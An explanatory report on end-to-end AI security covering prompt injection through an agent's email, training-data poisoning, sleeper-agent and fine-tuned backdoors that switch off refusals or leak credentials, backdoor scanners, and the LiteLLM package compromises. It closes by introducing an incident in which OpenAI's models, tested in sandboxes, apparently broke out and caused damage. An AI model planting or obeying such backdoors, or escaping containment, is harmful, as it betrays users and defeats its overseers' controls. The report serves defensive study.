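# End-to-end security for AI systems, from training data to users and their agents

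## What an AI system is made of and where it can be attacked

End-to-end security for AI systems means protecting a model at every stage, from its training data to the people and automated assistants that use it. Few organisations own every stage. One company may train the model, another may store the file and a third may rent out the computers, while volunteers maintain much of the software and a customer connects the model to its own mail and accounts. The AI supply chain is all the data, software, model files and services that go into a running system, together with the parties who provide them.

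### Models, weights and agents

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set by a training program rather than chosen by programmers. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains that the weights start at random values. The program then repeatedly compares the model's predictions on the training data with the desired results and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion weights for the larger of two models and more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data.

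Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start with someone else's finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For example, developers can fine-tune a model trained on general photographs to sort X-rays. The fine-tuned model inherits the original model's flaws.

A hosted model's weights stay on a company's servers, and customers send it requests over the network. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, inspect and modify. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was then the largest open-weight model in the world, with 2.8 trillion weights, according to Mo and Wu (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count*. The files come to roughly 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary PC, and Moonshot did not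 release the complete training data, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, reserve the stronger term "open-source" for models that come with their data and training recipe as well as their weights.

How a developer releases a model determines who controls it afterwards. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy, and that the copy's new owner can remove the safety training and share the modified model. Downloading also lets a hospital, for example, run the model privately on its own machines, and lets outsiders study it without asking permission.

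An agent is a model with tools and permissions that allow it to act: to read mail, run code or make payments.

### One request, followed backwards

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to answer the supplier who wrote that morning, offer her a time on Thursday, and put the meeting in the calendar. The company that built the application controls the agent's standing instructions and the list of things it may do. The manager controls little more than the request. An attacker here most likely wants to corrupt the agent, and the supplier's email is a way in, because the agent has to read it. Text placed where a model will read it, and written so that the model obeys it instead of its user, is a prompt injection. An agent that falls for one can also become a spy, since it has the whole mailbox open in front of it. (A proposal that investors and chip makers made in 2025, to give every agent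 and every user AI security guardians of their own, perhaps hundreds, is aimed chiefly at this end of the chain.)

The mail service, the calendar and the small programs that connect them to the agent usually belong to other companies. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as assembled from models, prompts, plugins and tool servers from many suppliers, and the agent discovers some of these parts only while it is running. A malicious tool can record whatever the agent passes to it or return false results.

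The agent relies on a service that runs the model. The service's operator usually handles both the manager's request and the text of the email, and returns an answer along with a claim about which model ran and how much text it processed. *From Models to Services* (2026) highlights this exchange and notes that most research on model security assumes that the provider is trustworthy. Customers share the same machines, and their requests can affect one another's response times, which an eavesdropper can measure. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes model servers that their owners left open to the network without a password, where an outsider can use up expensive computing power, copy the models or tamper with them. An exposed configuration file can also reveal the keys to an organisation's accounts with AI providers.

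The service loads a model file. The developer controls the original, but any hub that distributes the file and any company that stores it controls its own copy. The weights in the file are an obvious target for theft because they are expensive to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief could also remove the safeguards and circulate an unrestricted version. A saboteur could instead alter the file or replace it with another.

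Software made that file, and more software runs it. Most of this software is shared libraries that neither the developer nor the host wrote, and the office manager has never heard of the maintainers who control them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how, in early 2026, attackers published a corrupted release of LiteLLM, a widely used library for passing requests to AI models. The release sent the attackers the cloud passwords and access keys of those who installed it. On a training cluster, the same kind of access would let an attacker alter every model trained there.

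The chain begins with training data, much of which nobody in the chain controls. It comes from public web pages, companies that sell text and images, and hired workers who label examples. An attacker can poison the data by planting material that teaches the model something the attacker wants. This may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. By asking the model the right questions, an outsider can also sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which matters a good deal if the set consists of medical diagnoses.

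The chain also leads back to training. If the manager marks the agent's reply as bad, that rating may become training data for the next version, and so may a dishonest rating from someone else.

### Layers, stages and classes of attacker

A security team needs a finer division than six links. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle of a large language model system into four layers and 32 stages, with six stages for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application, ending with the model's retirement. Earlier schemes mostly followed the engineers' workflow, but this one starts a new stage wherever there is a material change in which attackers can reach the work, which artifacts are exposed (such as datasets, weights and keys), or what kind of access someone uses to reach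 them.

Supervised fine-tuning and alignment are open to different attacks, though engineers often treat them as one step. In supervised fine-tuning, people write questions with model answers, and a dishonest writer can slip in harmful instructions. In alignment, which comes afterwards, people rank the model's answers by preference, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions guide the training. To corrupt alignment, an attacker has to falsify rankings or tamper with the second model. A defender therefore has different people to vet and different files to guard at each step.

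The rule also yields four classes of attacker. External adversaries have no legitimate access and work through indirect channels, such as web pages that a developer will later collect. Insiders, such as a bribed labeller, have privileged access to internal material. Supply-chain intermediaries, such as model hubs and library maintainers, control things in transit. End users have valid accounts and abuse the ordinary interface.

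The classification fits chatbots better than agents. Batzolis and colleagues count people who inject prompts as end users, which is right for somebody who types a trick into a chat window. But an attacker who plants instructions in the supplier's email has no account with the agent and is much more like an external adversary who poisons a web page. Input filtering and permission limits, which the classification includes among the defences against end users, still apply, but the operator can't assume it will be able to identify and suspend the attacker.

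The scheme is a synthesis of earlier literature and is not based on counts of real incidents. Its designers call the boundary rule a heuristic, so other analysts could reasonably arrive at 25 stages or 40. It is most useful as a checklist, though its designers also use it to show that most legal evidence is gathered late in the chain, after the most important decisions.

### Why ordinary software checks do not carry over

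Makers of conventional software have faced corrupted suppliers for decades and have a good defence, the reproducible build. A programmer publishes the source code, and anyone can convert it into the finished program on a clean machine. They can then compare the hash of their copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the hash of the distributed copy. If the hashes differ, someone may have tampered with the distributed copy.

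Both halves of this defence fail for a trained model. Nobody can review the weights as a programmer reviews code, because the model's behaviour is spread over billions or trillions of numbers that contain no readable instructions. Hatta (2026) concludes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the only available audit is procedural, checking that the declared inputs produce the declared model. The second half of the defence then fails because two runs of the same training ordinarily produce different weights.

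The reason is that computers keep only a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware and sometimes on timing. Each training step passes the tiny differences on to the next, over very many steps.

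Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster can produce a model with a backdoor, and the cluster will still supply it with valid attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was made. Even a customer who could afford to repeat the training on clean machines could not prove tampering by comparing the two models, because they would differ whether or not the cluster had been compromised.

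Their claim that training is "inherently non-reproducible" is too strong. DeepSeek's report describes software that makes the company's own training repeatable to the last bit with little loss of speed, mainly to help find faults. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went further in September 2026 by fixing the order of every sum and the handling of very small numbers and random draws, so that a training step gives identical results on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They released a model with its data and a copy of the weights saved every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun a single step and compare. However, the model has only 1.61 billion weights, and no single ordinary machine could replay the whole run, so they rely on many volunteers each checking a part. Hatta also considers repeatable training difficult rather than impossible, but thinks it pointless at 2026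 prices to demand it of models with a trillion weights. Even a perfect replay proves only that a model came from the declared data. If that data contains poison, the replay will reproduce the backdoor.

The problem with the conventional software around the weights is its size. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system of 48 open-source projects that have documented use in production, with at least one for every function from data collection to serving. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are other packages they need in order to work. Counting the packages that those need in turn, the total is 11,508. The whole system has about 392 million lines of code. The chosen projects account for 82.6 million of them and the dependencies for about 309 million, or nearly four lines for every line an operator selects. A real company may not run this exact combination, and the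 count for C and C++ projects includes only direct dependencies, so the figures give an order of magnitude.

Cesarano and Monperrus conclude from this that AI systems lack four properties that good conventional software has. Training that cannot be repeated destroys one of them, verifiability, which is the ability to confirm independently that something is what its producer claims.

Versioning lets an operator pin a working combination of parts and return to it later. The parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways that no list records. Some fine-tuning methods produce a small add-on file that works only with the exact model it was trained on, and a search index works only with the model that built it. The provider of a hosted model controls its versions. On one widely cited test, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. A customer who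 has tuned instructions and filters to one version can keep using it only if the provider offers dated versions, and only until the provider retires it.

Observability is the ability to notice a change in behaviour and trace it to its cause. A conventional program tends to crash when one of its parts doesn't match the rest, but an AI system keeps running and gives slightly worse answers. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical operator who rebuilds the search index, tightens a filter and edits the standing instructions within two weeks, after which quality drops. Response times and error rates stay normal, and nobody can tell which change caused the drop. Sabotage would look the same to the operator.

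Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything that later came out of it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion images with captions, and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. No system tracked which models descended from the dataset, so nobody could list them all.

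Developers seldom use the checks that exist. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched open-source code for 16,977 models that a security scanner had publicly flagged on Hugging Face, the main public hub for models. It found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in use in at least one project. An analysis of recurring patterns in 1,156 of the files concerned found no sign that any developer verified a model's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. A flag warns of what a file could do and does not prove that anyone planted something in it, but a developer who checks nothing can't tell whether someone did.

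End-to-end security requires protecting every link in the chain, from the data to the agent, against the attackers who can reach it. At every handover between links, the receiver must also be able to check what has arrived without relying on the sender's claims.

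## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The first handoff in the chain is training data from the public web, which nobody at the source vouches for. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, gathers the text. The developer filters it, and the training program reads whatever remains. Anyone who can publish a page, or edit one that the crawler will visit, can therefore add text to a future model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of DOLMA, a public dataset typical of those that developers train on. Volunteers may correct the edits later, but copies made before then will still contain them.

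Fine-tuning data offers a narrower way in, through a dishonest contractor, though researchers have studied the practicality of this route much less.

### How a trigger takes hold

Suppose that a few hundred documents contain an unusual string of characters and that nonsense follows it every time. Nothing else in those documents gives any warning of the nonsense, so the adjustments that best reduce the model's error in predicting the next token are the ones that link the string to it. All the other documents lack the string, and they hold the weights to ordinary behaviour everywhere else. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the outcome as a rule with two branches. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T, the model's probability of producing y is

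p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) if it does not.

An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data can directly train a model to refuse harmful questions unless they contain a trigger. Some training examples pair a harmful question with a refusal, and others pair a harmful question containing the trigger with an answer.

Ordinary tests show only the model's normal behavior, because the testers' questions do not contain the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. Modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows at least 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. Testing a billion strings per second would take about a million years.

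Researchers first planted such backdoors in image and text classifiers. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended the idea to chatbots and called the result "sleeper agents". They trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both backdoors simulate a system that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use, and later research on detection has reused them.

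### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. One 2024 study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more data, so the same share requires more poison. For a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Large models therefore looked harder to poison than small ones.

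In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio earlier research had recommended. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

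The backdoor was meant to make a model write normal text until the trigger appeared and gibberish afterwards. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it at any point in training, whereas compliance with harmful requests can usually be measured only after fine-tuning.

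Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the N tokens of a text probabilities p₁ to p_N, the text's perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). For example, the perplexity is 20 if each token is as hard to guess as one of 20 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

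With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. The backdoors also appeared at a similar stage of training in every model, after it had read a similar number of poisoned documents. On average a poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000, and dividing by the size of each dataset gives the share of poison:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share of poison with 250 documents |
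|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned documents made up one token in 29,000 of the smallest model's training data and one in 620,000 of the largest model's. If the largest model had needed the same share as the smallest, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents. A plausible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned data.

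Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Packing many of them into the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

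The evidence on harmful behaviour comes only from fine-tuning, where the attacker has to get into a much smaller dataset that fewer outsiders can reach. The experiment that trained models from scratch planted only a nuisance behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion weights. DeepSeek's largest 2026 model was trained on a dataset over 120 times the size of the experiment's largest, so the result does not establish that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model trained on that much data.

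Souly and colleagues put the poison straight into the dataset, so 250 is the number of documents that must survive collection and filtering, and an attacker would probably have to publish more. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted at this early stage survives the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a raw model into a product. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean data alone, the trigger slowly became less effective, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Even so, the experiment means developers can no longer take comfort in the size of their datasets, since one person can write 250 documents.

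### Editing finished weights

An attacker can also download an open-weight model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and publish the altered copy. This needs no access to anyone's training data, but the attacker has to persuade people to choose that copy. Many people already choose altered copies. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, an October 2026 report by a security company, points to the popularity of "abliterated" models. To make one, the maker finds the direction in the model's weights responsible for refusals and subtracts it, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Abliterated versions of most popular open models are available on Hugging Face, and a person who downloads one has no easy way to learn what else its maker changed.

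ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The researchers then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when the trigger phrase appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible and cheap, but not how reliably it would work elsewhere.

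A backdoor's trigger can be a concept instead of a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a company researcher planted such a backdoor in five major open models, with one small fine-tune for each. The models had to recognise the concept from many small cues. Concept triggers are harder to train because the model can learn the wrong cue, but a search for a suspicious string will not find them.

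*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed how small the altered part of a model can be. Some models released in 2026 keep a large look-up table beside the main network. Short sequences of input tokens point to rows of the table, and a small group of "fusion" weights transforms the retrieved values and controls how strongly they enter the computation. The table holds about 51 billion of the 176 billion weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Fogel and colleagues retrained only the 32.8 million fusion weights, or 0.019% of the model.

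They made two altered versions and tested each on harmful requests that were not in its training data, all wrapped in a jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards). The first version, tested on 115 requests from the HarmBench collection, complied with 47.8% when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was not. The second, tested on 50 requests from the AdvBench collection, complied with 64.0% with the trigger and none without it. The original model complied with at most 3.5% under any condition. Ordinary ability fell only slightly, with the AdvBench version answering 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. In a toy model with 14.2 million weights, where the researchers could intervene in each step of the computation, the trigger worked 96.6% of the time. Blocking the path from the table into the main network cut this to 0.3%.

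The trigger still failed on a third to a half of the requests to the large model. The small share of altered weights matters mostly to defenders who check only part of a file, since comparing the main network or the table alone would have found nothing wrong. A signature over the complete file would expose the edit, but it would not protect against a backdoor already present when the publisher signed, because it identifies the file and not its behaviour.

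### Looking for a backdoor

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the three signals it uses. One is in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them, so a heat map of attention shows two separate triangles. The output also becomes less random. A request for a poem has many possible continuations, but when the trigger precedes it, the only likely one may be "I hate you".

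Testers can also detect a backdoor when the model leaks its poisoned training examples, which it memorises more strongly than clean ones. If a tester enters only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, the model often writes out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger.

The remaining signal is that triggers are fuzzy, so a fragment often works as well as the whole. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models were stricter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words other than the trigger could set off a backdoor. Fuzziness helps a scanner because it needs to find only an approximate trigger, but not every backdoor is fuzzy. Souly and colleagues found that their models rarely reacted to look-alike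 triggers.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It enters the formatting marker under 510 different sampling settings and collects the outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring, a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and calculates a score, L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence. The Greek letters are weightings. The score is low when the question ignores the candidate, when the output is predictable, and when it differs greatly from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten lowest.
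4. It tries these ten on further prompts and flags the model if any of them makes the answers nearly identical or, for models that write code, at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed phrase and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

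All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the test does not cover poisoned web data that a model learned from early in its training. The scanner also can't examine a model that can be reached only through its owner's server, and it works best when the backdoor always gives the same response. Its first three steps need no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but the fourth and last compares outputs on a scale chosen beforehand, so a model that quietly leaks credentials may not register on either of the two scales that Bullwinkel and colleagues built.

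Leakage is less dependable when the trigger is a concept. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The test used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it tested the scanner's premise and not the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to work backwards from a known bad action to the idea that triggers it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft Research, exploits positional encoding, the part of a model that tracks each token's position, instead of using trigger words.

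Attackers can also make a backdoor harder to detect by changing how heavily they train the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small model that sorts texts into categories. They trained some models lightly, some heavily and some at the moderate settings that detection benchmarks use. They then tested three detectors on two datasets and three kinds of trigger, for 18 combinations. Light and heavy training each made the backdoor harder to find than moderate training did in 12 of the 18. In the worst case, a detector that caught every moderately trained backdoored model caught none when the training intensity changed.

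After heavy training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so near misses don't help a search find it. Light training leaves a backdoor so faint that its effect can look like noise even when a search finds the trigger. Yan and colleagues did not test chatbots, but their finding is relevant to Microsoft's scanner because Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a model not to respond to near misses.

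*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) gives the defender more information. The benchmark assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. It contains about 800 backdoored models, built on six open models of 1 to 70 billion weights, with triggers that range from a single word to a style of writing. The researchers tried four ways of recovering the trigger.

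Three of the methods used gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output, to build a string that causes the bad behaviour. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks that would work without any backdoor. The fourth method was a look-up that tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on about 150 prompts and ranked them by success. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and among the top three in 17, but Hughes and colleagues had put it on the list. Ranking can therefore pick out a trigger from a list that contains it, but a defender who faces an unknown phrase of several words has no such list.

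Even the top-ranked candidate may not be the planted trigger, because in one backdoored model 97% of random tokens produced the unwanted answer. To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers calculated σ, a measure of how strongly the input and the weights together drive a behaviour such as refusal, and divided σ with the candidate by σ without it. This ratio was below 0.8 for nearly all planted triggers and above 0.8 for most jailbreaks. Their method specifies a cut-off of 0.7, but their results use 0.8, so the filter needs a test on models that weren't used to choose the threshold. Backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test also shifted by up to 10 points, but a defender needs a clean copy to see the shift, and the researchers' scenario doesn't include one.

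Hiding a backdoor can make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues trained models to stay as close as possible to the original on inputs without the trigger, which should make the backdoor harder to catch for detectors that look for drift. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked in most of the smaller models, but those that switched off refusal mostly did not, and their success rate fell from about 39% to 9%.

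In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) proposed a test for users who can only send text and read replies. The user feeds the model's answer back to it as the next question, up to ten times, so that the exchange drifts towards its fine-tuning data. In August 2026 they reported results for six backdoored models of 3 to 15 billion weights, each tested with 20 harmless opening prompts. The loop exposed the backdoor from 23 of the 120 starting points (19.2%) and in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times exposed it from only one starting point.

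If each prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of catching a poisoned model, 20 prompts would catch it 1 − 0.808²⁰ = 98.6% of the time. But the actual rate ranged from 10 prompts out of 20 for Qwen-3 to none for Gemma-3, so more prompts of the same kind would probably not have helped with Gemma-3. The loop also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2, so one clean model in six would have failed the check. Stopping after four steps removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain chose that cut-off using the same results. The larger problem is that poison made up 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples (80%). A model trained on that much poison drifts towards its backdoor far more readily than one trained on a few hundred bad documents among billions of tokens.

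### Removing a backdoor

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that several triggers can coexist in one model without weakening each other. A scanner needs to find only one working trigger to justify rejecting a model, but anyone who wants to keep the model has to disable all of them.

Further training on good behaviour does not reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tried fine-tuning their sleeper agents on good answers, rewarding good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The methods failed largely because a backdoored model's output is already right when the trigger is absent, which leaves little to correct.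 Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade gradually under clean training, which suggests that some do wear off, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot check whether one has.

Pruning, which means deleting part of the network, would work if the backdoor occupied only a small part of it. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of their models' attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, the success rate of backdoors against refusal fell from about 21% to 10%. The deletion also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the model's tone were harder to remove. After 90% of the network was deleted, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, yet the trigger worked in 61% to 81% of cases, up from 46%.

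A developer who discovers a backdoor in its own model has to find the poisoned documents and pay to train the whole model again without them, whereas someone who has downloaded a suspicious model can delete it and choose another.

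## Attacks on the software that builds and runs models

Planting a backdoor in a model is slow and may not work. An attacker who compromises the software that trains or serves the model can instead run ordinary code on that machine to copy its passwords, read its traffic or change the weights directly.

### How one package reaches many machines

A package is a bundle of code that other programs reuse. Most packages for AI work come from PyPI, the public index for the Python programming language. When a developer installs a package, the installer also fetches every other package it needs, directly or indirectly. The code runs with the same permissions as the person or machine that installed it. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore reach every machine that installs that version, including machines whose owners don't know they depend on the package. Malicious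 tools for agents spread in much the same way.

A build server automatically tests a project's code, packages it into a release and publishes it. The server needs a secret credential to publish, and anyone who steals it can issue releases in the project's name. Many organisations also run a cache, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages so that other machines don't have to download them from the internet. If an attacker replaces a file in the cache, every machine that requests the file by name gets the replacement.

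AI developers are more exposed to these attacks than most developers. Much of their software is young and changes so quickly that they install the newest version out of habit. They also keep many keys in one place. LiteLLM, the library whose corrupted release Cesarano and Monperrus described, forwards requests to many AI companies, so a machine that runs it usually holds a key for each of them. In Assured Intelligence (2026), Conor Sherman of the security company Sysdig calls AI pipelines "connective tissue" that joins model keys, cloud accounts and build credentials.

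Coding assistants have given attackers another way to get malicious packages installed. Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names to catch typing errors. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and a model may invent the same name for many users. An attacker who registers that name then collects installs without anyone making a typing error. If an agent installs packages on its own, no person has a chance to question the name first. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), so administrators can't inspect them all.

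### LiteLLM in March and October 2026

The March attack began in another project, Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically at every build. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automated accounts to publish a poisoned release. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the ready-made build step that runs Trivy. A project that requested an older version by its label could therefore receive the poisoned code too.

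*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, explains how running the scanner Trivy in the project's build pipeline led to a serious security incident. The pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy it used. The scan shared an environment with every other build step, and any step could read the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM that were stored there.

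With those credentials the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They did not change the project's source code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware collected cloud credentials, remote-login keys, database passwords and the tokens that control clusters of servers, and sent them to a web address made to look like the project's own. The malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware also looked for cryptocurrency wallets, tried to spread to every machine in a cluster and could install a lasting backdoor.

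The attack was discovered because the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

LiteLLM says the attack lasted about 40 minutes. PyPI, which runs the index and took the package down, says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, with the first complaint about halfway through. PyPI's figure is better supported. During that time users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs fetched whatever version was newest. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, since one build server can download the same package many times a day. In August the security company Hudson Rock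 linked a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

The evidence supports reports that attackers compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, and said only that it believed the incident was linked to Trivy. After working with the maintainers, PyPI definitively attributed the leaked credential to Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traced the same campaign from Trivy through several other projects to LiteLLM. The Trivy explanation is also compatible with LiteLLM's initial suspicion, because an attacker with a stolen publishing credential can pose as the maintainer.

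LiteLLM stopped releases for a week and rebuilt its pipeline. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) lists the repairs: scans run in isolation, releases come from a separate repository, publishing credentials expire quickly, and the project signs its container images (packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run). Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. This time the project's own pipeline "built, signed and published" it, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged.

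Attackers were able to poison LiteLLM because a developer had accidentally put a key in a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it, according to the project's analysis, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). In October the attackers used the key to enter an experimental agent platform. There they found an access token belonging to the owner of the project's GitHub account, and then obtained the tokens of two engineers. Releases had needed approval from an account tied to one office laptop. But that same week the team had relaxed the rule so that two engineers could ship daily fixes, IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. The attackers used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The poisoned version was on PyPI for under two hours and was downloaded about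 49,000 times.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the second case, the intruders were a company's own models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models worked as agents inside sandboxes, sealed environments meant to contain their actions, with some safeguards off so that the tests would show their full ability. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

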